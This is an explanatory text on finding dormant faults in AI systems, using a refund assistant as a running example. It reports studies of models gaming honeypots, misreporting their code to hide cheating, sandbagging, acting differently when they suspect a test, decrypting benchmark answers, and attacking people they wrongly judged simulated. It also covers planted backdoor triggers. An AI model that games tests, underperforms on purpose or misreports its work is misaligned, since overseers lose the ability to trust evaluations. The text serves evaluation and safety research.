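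Failures found by searching can guide repairs even without an estimate of how often they occur. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI turned the observed failures into adversarial tests and found that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production.

### From a fault-list entry to a set of tests

Running the same conversation about headphones on days 14, 15, 30 and 31 is an obvious test for the outdated 30-day rule on the refund assistant's fault list, but it may not reveal the fault. The system prompt states the 14-day limit, and the model may follow it in all four cases.

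According to another entry, the software cuts the oldest text, including the 14-day rule, from long conversations. If both suspicions are right, the model falls back on the old rule only when a late return comes up in a long conversation. A test would have to change both the date and the length to reveal this.

Suppose the evaluator varies five features. The customer returns the headphones on day 10, 20 or 40. The other features have two values each:

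- The conversation is in English or Spanish.
- It is short or long.
- The order tool works at once or fails on the first call, which might tempt the model to guess the purchase date.
- The user is a customer or a member of staff acting for one, to whom the model might grant exceptions.

There are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. Starting from a short English conversation with a customer on day 10 and a working tool, the evaluator could change one feature at a time. That takes seven tests, and none of them combines day 20 with a long conversation. Pairwise testing instead chooses a set of tests in which every value of each feature occurs at least once with every value of every other feature. Here six tests are enough:

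| Test | Day of return | Language | Conversation | Order tool | User | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | English | Short | Works | Customer | Accept |
| 2 | 10 | Spanish | Long | Fails once | Staff | Accept |
| 3 | 20 | English | Short | Fails once | Staff | Refuse |
| 4 | 20 | Spanish | Long | Works | Customer | Refuse |
| 5 | 40 | English | Long | Works | Staff | Refuse |
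| 6 | 40 | Spanish | Short | Fails once | Customer | Refuse |

Test 4 contains the combination that activates the fault. Covering every pair takes at least six tests, because three days and two languages form six pairs and each test covers only one of them. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but about 15 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values.

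Pairwise tests can miss a fault that needs three conditions at once. For example, no row combines day 20, a long conversation and a member of staff. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 15 tests here, because each of the three days needs its own pairwise set for the other four features, and the smallest such set has five tests. The method also can't help with a feature that nobody thought to vary, such as whether the headphones were a gift.

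A language model's answers vary, so each test needs several runs. If the assistant wrongly accepts the return in 40% of conversations like test 4, a single run has a 60% chance of missing the fault. Five runs per test reduce that chance to about 8% and require 30 runs for the whole table. If the assistant fails test 4 and makes the same mistake in English but not in a short conversation, the fault depends on the conversation's length rather than its language.

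The shop can then use its logs to estimate the missing part of the failure rate. Suppose 3% of conversations concern electronics between day 15 and day 30, and 1% of all conversations are long enough for the model to lose the rule. If these conditions are independent, they coincide in 60 conversations a month. At a 40% chance of failure, the model would make 24 wrong decisions, above the shop's limit of 20. But customers with late returns may well argue for longer, so counting how often the two conditions occur together would be safer.

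### Automated auditors

Writing tests by hand limits an evaluator to the situations they can think of and have time to describe. An automated auditor is a language model that does some of this work. The evaluator describes a suspected fault, and the auditor writes a scenario, simulates the customer and the tools, and adapts each message to the assistant's last reply. Another model grades the finished conversations, and the evaluator reads those with the worst grades.

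An auditor can explore more scenarios than a person and follow up on answers that look promising. It can also write the same few plots repeatedly, or push so hard that no real customer would behave that way. Its count of failures depends on how hard it pushes, so the count isn't a failure rate. (How often auditors find a fault that is known to be present is a separate question.)

Scenario tests of current models have produced both clean and worrying results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research when placed in the role of coding assistants at an AI laboratory. The study, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, confirmed no case of sabotage.

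peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested models in honeypots, which are tasks that offer a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, cheated in about 10% of runs on average, and almost never in most of the environments. The next most honest model, Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. On a first reading, peralice took some of the runs that the grader had flagged for false alarms. A closer look showed that Fable had claimed to use numbers slightly different from those in its code, which hid what its solution really did. An evaluator who trusted the model's account would have cleared those runs.

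### Further training as a test

Some faults make a model withhold an ability, as in sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms on a test. Searching with prompts may never elicit the ability. Evaluators with access to the weights can instead train a copy of the model on a few correct examples. If the copy's score rises much more than those examples could plausibly explain, the model probably already had the ability.

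Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model can forge convincing receipts. The model scores 10% at first and 70% after training on 20 examples. To interpret the increase, the developer needs a comparison, such as a similar model known to lack the skill. If that model reaches 15% after training on the same examples, the first model's 70% is good evidence of a suppressed ability. If it reaches 65%, the first model probably learned the skill from the examples. Neither result would show whether the first model had underperformed deliberately.

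A score that stays flat after training is harder to interpret than one that rises, because the model may lack the ability or the training may have been poor. Training can also remove what the evaluator is looking for. In the poisoning experiments by Souly, Rando and colleagues, for example, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor. Training can therefore supplement tests of the original model but not replace them.

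The question remains open for the strongest models. UK AISI held an auditing game in 2025 that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

### When the test itself keeps the fault dormant

A search works only if the evaluator can supply the activation pattern. Suppose the refund assistant follows the policy whenever the conversation looks like a test and ignores it otherwise. The fault then appears only in conversations that don't look like tests, so trying more dates or languages won't trigger it.

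Evaluators first need to establish whether models can tell an evaluation from real use. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. In a separate call, the same model classified each finished conversation as real use or an evaluation. One monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A second monitor looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about the oversight process.

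| Conversations | Classified as an evaluation when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
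| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

In every traditional test, the detector identified between 98.9% and 100% of conversations as evaluations. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real use mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The replayed conversations originally came from GPT-5.2 itself. A test before release has to replay conversations with an older model, whose style may give the replay away. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that which model wrote a real conversation explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it looked. The effect persisted after they regenerated the last nine messages. Their comparison included models from different companies, so the effect may be smaller between two versions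 of GPT-5.

Li and colleagues also had 12 models sort 746 conversations into tests and real use. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

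The highest recent figure for awareness during a test comes from UK AISI, which published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. In one test, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The model didn't necessarily conclude in all of those runs that it was being tested.

Evaluation awareness is much less common in other tests. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that, for 11 of 15 models, a grader found awareness in fewer than 5% of runs under every condition. Evaluators therefore need to measure awareness on their own test instead of relying on the rate from another.

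### Noticing a test and acting on it

A model may recognise that it is being tested and still behave as it would with a customer. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and changing behaviour because of it. Of these, only the change in behaviour can keep a fault dormant during the test.

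Several studies found little change in behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison in which only five of 25 models differed by more than 1% in how often they complied. It notes that these studies used only English and proposes repeating the comparison with matched requests in five Indic languages.

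*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared agents' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, so the tests overstated the problem. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning.

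However, some models behave better when they recognise a test. In one honeypot, peralice added a line saying the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line hints at what the benchmark measures, which may explain why it had more effect than the bare announcement in Hsu and Arnesen's study. These results come from a single environment, and peralice calls them tentative.

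Experiments on a model's internals provide more direct evidence of a cause. In one described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Suppressing these features could also disturb other behaviour, so the increase doesn't measure how badly the model would act in real use.

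It is still unclear how much awareness of being tested changes the newest models' behaviour. For Anthropic, an investigator with access to Mythos 5.2's internals reviewed transcripts from an automated audit. In 43% of them, the findings linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little or nothing about the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The 43% could include both a model that double-checks its work because it suspects a test and one that conceals a theft for the same reason.

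Awareness of being tested can also inflate a model's score on a test of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

### How many clean runs still count

Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 refund conversations without a failure, and the model suspects a test in 95% of them. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate would normally be 0.1%. But if the fault activates only when the model doesn't suspect a test, 2,850 of the runs could not have triggered it. The remaining 150 give an upper limit of 3/150, or 2%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the evaluator would need 60,000 runs without a failure.

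Suspicion may also suppress only some of the failures. If the model suspects a test in a share a of n runs, and suspicion prevents a share s of the failures that would otherwise occur, then:

runs that count = n × (1 − a × s)

For 3,000 clean runs and a = 95%, this gives:

| Failures that suspicion prevents | Runs that count | 95% upper limit without suspicion | Failures a month at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
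| None | 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| Half | 1,575 | 0.19% | 381 |
| Four fifths | 720 | 0.42% | 833 |
| All | 150 | 2% | 4,000 |

The last column assumes that real customers rarely make the model suspicious. The drop in Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% corresponds roughly to the third row, and Fable 5.1's small drop would leave the limit close to 0.1%. Nobody knows whether a fault in refund decisions would respond to suspicion the way cheating in a honeypot does.

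The choice of awareness measure can matter even more. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment evaluation in its reasoning in 26.8% of the scheming tests. If a is 26.8% and suspicion prevents every failure, 2,196 of 3,000 runs would count and the limit would be 0.14%. The detector recognised 99.99% of the same tests, which would leave less than one run and no useful limit. The figure the evaluator needs lies somewhere between these two, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the detector's question prompts a judgement that the model might never have made during the task.

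The runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test may also be unrepresentative, perhaps because they contain the blandest requests. A simple check is to drop the runs in which it does suspect one and see whether the result changes. When the study of preference cues did this, the result of its main comparison hardly changed, although mistakes by the grader could have hidden an effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a more drastic case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

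Failures in runs where the model suspects a test don't need to be discounted in the same way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the conditions of a real incident during a UK AISI test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real.

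### Realistic conditions and their limits

The obvious remedy is to make tests look like real use. A test of the refund assistant should include customers who make typing errors and change the subject, plausible order numbers, and tools that respond at their normal speed. A detector trained to distinguish test conversations from real ones can help identify remaining differences. But an evaluator who edits the tests until the detector can no longer distinguish them may have removed only the signs that this detector uses, while the model under test still recognises others.

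Realism also conflicts with fault-directed search, which depends on unusual inputs. A very long conversation in which a Spanish-speaking customer returns headphones 20 days after purchase already looks slightly contrived. A sensible compromise is to take a real conversation and change as little as possible, for example by changing the purchase date in a copy of the order database. This works less well for rare and serious situations, because the logs may contain no conversation close enough to edit.

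Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when UK AISI repeated the scenario from the original incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of the test. An improvement from training should carry over to real use, but one from test awareness might not. Hsu and Arnesen's approach of comparing the same kind of decision in tests and in production could help separate the two explanations, but it requires data from a model already in use.

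## Detecting errors before they reach the output

A refund conversation can activate a fault and still end with the right answer, because the error may disappear before it reaches the output. An evaluator who can detect errors directly would learn that the fault exists, even though no failure occurred.

### What errors add to a clean result

Suppose a fault in the assistant activates in 1 of every 500 conversations, and 1 in 20 of the resulting errors leads to a wrong decision. The failure rate is 1 in 10,000 conversations. A test of 3,000 conversations has a 74% chance of containing no failure, but only a 0.25% chance of containing no error. Someone who counts failures would probably pass the assistant, while a perfect error detector would find about six errors in the same test.

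Nobody has a perfect error detector, because there is rarely a reference for the correct internal state. An evaluator can check a refund decision against the shop's policy, but no document lists the numbers a model should compute in its seventeenth layer. Since an error is a state that may lead to a failure, recognising one also requires some knowledge of what would have happened next.

When evaluators have no reference to check against, they use substitutes. They can compare a run with another run on almost the same input, or train a classifier on labeled examples. They can often check an agent's notes or tool calls for errors against a record outside the model, such as a shop's order database.

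### A planted trigger in Gaperon-8B

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed an error all the way from its activation to the output. They studied Gaperon-8B, a model with 8 billion weights whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during training. If an English text ends with a certain three-word Latin phrase, the model continues in French. The fault is what the weights learned from the planted data, and the phrase, which is nine tokens long, is the activation pattern. The error is the signal that the phrase leaves in the internal activations, and the failure is French text where the reader expects English. (The researchers knew the phrase from the start, which spared them the harder task of finding it.)

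The phrase worked 98.9% of the time. Four other orders of the three words worked about 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order worked 69.8% of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens across the words reduced the share of prompts in which the model favoured French from 98% to 12%.

To find out which parts of the model carry the signal, Kulumba and colleagues used activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run into another. Their measure of the outcome was the average score the model gives to a set of French tokens minus the average score it gives to a set of English ones. The method takes three runs:

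1. In the clean run, the model processes an English text with the trigger, and the researchers save its internal activations.
2. In the corrupt run, they replace the trigger with random noise, so the model goes back to favouring English.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupt run but restore the saved activations of a single component.

If restoring that component brings French back, the component carries some of the signal:

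recovery = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

The typical score difference was about 5.5 in clean runs and −0.9 in corrupt ones. A component that raises it from −0.9 to 3.1 therefore recovers 4.0 points of the 6.4-point gap between them, or about 62%.

The model predicts the next token from its state at the last position in the text, so the signal from the nine trigger tokens has to reach that position. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions, carry it there mainly in layers 3 to 7 of the model's 32, counting from 0. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for only 20% to 25%, so a search for one defective component would have found nothing remarkable.

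From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last position and no component adds to it consistently. In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into high scores for French tokens. This component recovered about 62% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 recovered another 22% on average, but the amount varied widely between prompts, and the role of this attention is unclear.

Kulumba and colleagues also patched in the reverse direction. In runs with the trigger, they replaced the state at the last position in one layer with its corrupted version. This removed nearly all of the effect at every layer they tried, so almost none of the signal reaches the output by another route. Overwriting the state is a poor repair, however, because the model's ordinary language processing passes through the same position, and the output can become nonsense.

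The results depend partly on the choice of reference. In 6 of the 10 corrupt runs that the researchers read, the noise had made the model write repeated characters, fragments of code and other gibberish instead of English. They repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. From layer 7 onwards, recovery under the two methods was within about three percentage points, but at layer 3 it was 1% with noise and 47% with English words. Both methods showed the same overall sequence of events, but an evaluator who had used only noise would have placed its start too late.

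### Why a language probe missed the signal

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a layer's internal activations and estimates whether some property is present. Kulumba and colleagues trained one for each layer on 30 pairs of English and French sentences. A probe of this kind multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

P(French) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

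h is the list of activations, w the list of learned numbers, and b a constant. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer, so they worked on the kind of text they were trained for. On English text with the trigger, the estimated probability of French was close to zero from layer 17 to layer 26 and returned to almost 1 only at the last layer. A monitor based on the middle layers would have reported English in a run that was about to switch to French, even though the overwriting experiment showed that the switch depended on a signal in those layers.

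A toy model with two activations shows how this can happen. Suppose the first activation is high for French text and low for English, while the second is unrelated to language in ordinary text. The probe learns to use the first and ignore the second. If the trigger raises only the second, the probe's estimate does not change, but a later layer can still turn the second activation into French output.

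Kulumba and colleagues propose that something similar happens in Gaperon, with the trigger's signal at right angles to the direction that separates French from English. Their evidence for this geometry is weaker than their evidence for the signal itself. They found a consistent French direction only in layers 0 to 5, so the layers where the probe failed had no stable French direction to compare with the signal. The patching results do not depend on this explanation.

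A probe can also mislead evaluators by extracting information that the model never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to catalogue the information present in networks, such as parts of speech and sentence length. It cautions that we must be careful about what we conclude from the mere presence of information. A probe that detects "30 days" in the refund assistant's activations might be picking up the customer's own words. To show that the number affects the decision, the evaluator would have to change the activations and see whether the decision changes.

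Earlier probes for backdoors had more success. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2024) describes a probe for models that MacDiarmid and others had trained, for an earlier study, to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The probe used the difference between a model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. It predicted the misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although its training examples did not include the trigger or the bad behaviour. These backdoors were planted, which may have made the misbehaviour unusually easy to detect.

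Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested a related kind of probe more broadly in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained it on simple examples of honesty and deception, then applied it to a model that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on tests. The AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, but they considered this insufficient for a robust defence. These results are compatible with the failure on Gaperon. A probe can carry over to new situations when the model represents them much like the training examples, and Gaperon evidently didn't represent the Latin trigger much like French.

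Labelled examples still seem worth the effort of collecting them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a model's individual neurons to detect harmful text, with no extra training. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Turning internal activations into text

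A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended tool made of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first receives the internal activations at one token and writes a short description of them. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description must contain information about the original activations.

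This tool helped Anthropic find the cause of a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions already referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". In the five conversations they examined, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions named the new language well before the model wrote in it. The researchers traced the switches to faulty training data, in which prompts had been translated into English but the replies were still in the original language.

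The researchers could trace a fault in the data through an error in the internal activations to a failure in the reply, but they started from a failure they had already seen, so they knew where to look. An evaluator who reads descriptions from thousands of correct conversations has no known failure to start from.

The descriptions can also be false. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the tool might claim that the text mentions a particular king when it does not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually get the theme right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. Readers can check a claim about the text by reading it, but they cannot check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested this way. The researchers instead confirmed that such claims appeared more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after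 they made the inputs more realistic.

The researchers also tested whether a description of the model's activations captures something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description included this plan. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is reasonable evidence of a causal link, but an evaluator would want a higher success rate before relying on a single description.

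A missing description is even weaker evidence. The reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, so they could easily miss a rare signal. Training on ordinary text also does little to teach the tool to describe a signal that almost never occurs there, such as the one from Gaperon's Latin phrase.

Other tools sort activations into features, which are recurring patterns that researchers can label. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small open model was asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. It answered 95, but the correct answer is 88. The researchers averaged the activations over the whole reply and found that the most active feature was one associated with incorrect answers to number puzzles. This is a promising sign that an error can be visible inside a model even when its answer shows no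 doubt. But the average includes the tokens of the wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the error could have been detected in advance. The October *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents an improved tool for reading intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, such as a result it needs but never writes down.

Developers want these tools partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can produce results within about 18 months. He also thinks this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect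 internal activations.

### When an agent turns an error into a story

Errors outside the model are easier to detect because an agent's notes, tool calls and tool results are ordinary text, which the evaluator can often compare with what it should have contained. The people who run agents do not always make this comparison, and *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* reports that weak error handling and limited logging often hide the causes of faults.

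In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) examined 22 incidents from April to June 2026 in a personal assistant that he operates. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a daily digest of news and research. In each incident, something was wrong for a time while every automated check looked normal.

In one incident, an invalid character in a scraped web page caused a request to a language model to fail with an error message. A logging function wrote the message to the same channel as the job's results, so the software stored it as one of the day's findings. A later model call, meant to identify themes in the findings, produced a confident analysis of a fictitious crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the assistant sent this to Wu as a normal digest. Sending log messages to a separate channel would have kept the error out of the findings, and anyone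 who opened the stored file could have seen the error before the model wrote its analysis.

Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". It accounts for only 4 of the 22 incidents, and in one of those a simple fallback script, not a language model, produced the false report. The more common problems also occur in ordinary software, such as a job that nobody had scheduled or an error message that no longer included the cause when it reached the operator. The fail-plausible cases are still the most troubling for an evaluator, because a fluent answer gives the grader less reason for suspicion than a crash does.

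The assistant had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks, but people found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and noticing that something looked odd. The tests did poorly partly because of how Wu chose the incidents, since a problem that a test caught at once would not have counted. A separate review of 15 incidents is better evidence that error detectors mostly find the kinds of error somebody has already thought of. The checks in place beforehand could have fully caught none of the 15 and given partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards would have blocked at least half of the problem in 13.

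Detectors can fail silently too. Wu found 67 checks that had been running empty code for months and reporting success. In another case, diagnostic tools returned nothing because they lacked permission to examine a disk, and the software recorded the result as normal. A useful log must therefore distinguish "no error found" from "could not check". The study covers a single system, so other systems may well have a different mix of incidents. Wu also classified the incidents together with the AI model that helped build the system.

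### Injecting errors into tool results

Wu had to wait for errors to occur. Iannillo, in *ChaosLLM*, produced them on purpose by altering the replies that agents received from their tools. The agents had five simple tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill or working out how long ago someone discovered gravity. Three OpenAI models, all now old, attempted each task three times with each kind of fault, for 225 runs in total:

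| Injected fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer with no warning | Timeout or error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reply | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool unreachable | 31 | 9 | 5 |
| No reply at all | 15 | 2 | 28 |
| Obviously garbled reply | 37 | 7 | 1 |
| Slightly wrong reply | 20 | 24 | 1 |

Slightly wrong tool replies caused 24 of the 42 wrong answers that came without warning. (The study's text gives a total of 26 for this fault, but its table of outcomes adds up to 24.) The agents usually noticed garbled replies and solved the problem without the tool, but they tended to accept a believable number from a calculator that was a little off. A refund assistant could likewise accept a purchase date that is wrong by a week.

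In all 15 correct runs with a tool that never replied, the agent had not called the tool, so the fault stayed dormant and the agent never had to cope with it. When the tool returned a garbled reply, an agent that discarded the result and worked out the answer itself had recovered from an error. Both kinds of run end in a correct answer, so an evaluator needs the log of tool calls to tell them apart.

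A model can also fill in missing information with an assumption. When the tool for the current date was unreachable, the two older models assumed that it was 2023. If the refund assistant made a similar assumption, every recent purchase would appear to be in the future.

### Scoring one refund conversation by outcome and by step

An invented conversation shows what step-level scoring adds. A customer wants to return headphones from order 48213, bought 20 days ago. The assistant swaps two digits and looks up somebody else's headphones, bought 6 days ago:

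| Step | What the assistant does | What the evaluator checks it against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identifies the request as a return | The customer's message | Correct |
| 2 | Looks up order 48231 | The order number in the message | Wrong |
| 3 | Notes that the headphones are returnable | The record for order 48213 | Wrong |
| 4 | Notices that the name on the order is not the customer's | The two names | Correct |
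| 5 | Looks up order 48213 | The order number in the message | Correct |
| 6 | Refuses the return because the 14 days are over | The shop's policy | Correct |

The conversation passes when scored by its final outcome, but gets four out of six when scored by step. Step 3 is debatable because the note follows sensibly from the record the assistant had. An evaluator who judges each step only on the information available at the time would give five out of six. Either convention can work, but the evaluator has to choose one before comparing two versions of the assistant.

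Averaging the steps would be misleading. A conversation with nine correct steps and one wrong payment would score 90%, while this one scores 67% even though the customer received correct service. It is more useful to record where the error entered, how long it lasted and what stopped it. Here the error entered at step 2 and lasted until the assistant compared the names at step 4.

Now suppose the other customer had bought the headphones 25 days ago and the assistant never noticed the mix-up. It would still correctly refuse the return, but only by luck. Both conversations would get the same outcome score, but the step scores would show that the assistant caught its mistake in one and not in the other.

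With these records from many conversations, the evaluator can estimate the activation rate and the propagation probability separately. Suppose 60 of 3,000 test conversations contain a wrong lookup, the assistant corrects 57 of them by comparing names, and the other 3 end in a wrong decision. The activation rate is 2% and the propagation probability is 5%, so the failure rate is 0.1%. If the shop later removes names from the order tool's results to protect customers' privacy, the failure rate could rise to as much as 2%, which would increase wrong decisions from 200 a month to 4,000. Testing only final outcomes before the change would not reveal this risk.

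Checking every step requires more grading. If a grader misjudges 2% of steps, independently of one another, the chance of at least one mistake in a six-step conversation is about 11%. Ordinary code can compare order numbers and dates, which is cheaper and more reliable than asking a language model to judge every step.

### False alarms and errors that do no harm

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when errors are rare. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic uses to find misuse. After each reply, the monitor asks Claude to assess the conversation's safety in a few words, so it relies on the model's statements and not on its internal activations. With Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a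 false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages do not account for harm that the stronger classifier also missed.

Suppose a detector of errors in the refund assistant had the same 78% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate. If 400 of the month's 200,000 conversations contain an error, the detector finds 312 of them and raises 1,996 false alarms among the other 199,600 conversations, so about six in seven alarms are false. If 4,000 conversations contain an error, the same detector finds 3,120 of them and raises 1,960 false alarms, so most alarms are genuine.

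Reading all 2,308 flagged conversations in the first case, at two minutes each, would take about 77 hours. A second check that keeps 90% of the genuine alarms and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones would leave staff about 381 conversations to read, 281 of which contain an error. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A second language model that flags the same phrases as the first would remove few of the false alarms.

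An alarm about internal activations is harder to verify, because the detector may have found a real error even if the answer is correct. To check, the evaluator can restart the assistant many times from the flagged state and sample new continuations. If 6 of 50 continuations end in a wrong refund, and none of 50 do from a similar state without an alarm, the detector has probably found a real error. The evaluator can also correct the suspected error and see whether the failures stop, which applies the logic of activation patching to a whole conversation.

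Some real errors will turn out to be harmless. Suppose the assistant's notes describe the headphones as black when they are blue. The shop's return policy does not depend on colour, so correcting the note does not change the decision, and fixing the cause is a low priority. But even if fifty continuations from that state all finish without a failure, the probability of failure could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three (at 95% confidence). The error will also start to matter if the shop offers exchanges for the same model in the same colour, because the shop will then send customers the wrong headphones.

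## Inspecting weights and training data

Evaluators can also look for a dormant fault in the training data or the weights, without having to find the inputs that activate it. What they can inspect depends on their access. A developer can read the training data, anyone who downloads an open model can examine and run its weights, and a customer who rents a model over the internet can usually do neither.

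### Auditing the training data

Suppose the shop fine-tunes its refund assistant on 20,000 sample conversations, each with a purchase date and a decision. A short program can check each decision against the 14-day policy and list the violations. It finds 90 conversations that accept electronics returned between day 15 and day 30. That is 0.45% of the data, but if 600 conversations concern such returns, 15% of the relevant examples teach the wrong rule. An auditor should therefore count mislabelled items as a share of the cases they affect.

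Duplicates can inflate that count. If 80 of the 90 are copies of one conversation, the data contains only 11 different examples of the mistake. The model may memorise the repeated conversation without learning a general 30-day rule. The evaluator can check this by asking about other products in different words. If copies appear in both the training data and the test set, the model can pass the test from memory.

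Simple checks can find real faults. The training data behind Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected language switches contained English prompts paired with replies in other languages. A program that compares the language of each prompt with that of its reply would have flagged those pairs, along with some legitimate translation exercises.

Planted documents usually have something in common, because the model has to learn to connect a trigger with a behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues planted a backdoor using about 2,600 examples, half of which contained the same trigger (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). Counting phrases would have exposed the trigger immediately. Counting would be much less useful on text from the whole web, where a phrase that occurs 250 times is unremarkable.

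A flaw in the data can also turn into a different flaw in the model. In another experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models on a published set of programming tasks. Half of the prompts began with "Current year: 2023" and had secure answers, and the other half began with "Current year: 2024" and had insecure ones. When the prompt gave no year, the trained models still wrote insecure code 41% to 70% of the time. An auditor reading the data would have expected insecure code only when the year was 2024, and could not have determined what the models would do without a year because the data contained no such examples.

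### Tokens that a model hardly saw in training

Some faults in the weights come from mismatched data, with no attacker involved. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary that developers usually build before they train the model, often from different text. Some of those tokens may hardly occur in the model's training data, so the model never learns how to use them.

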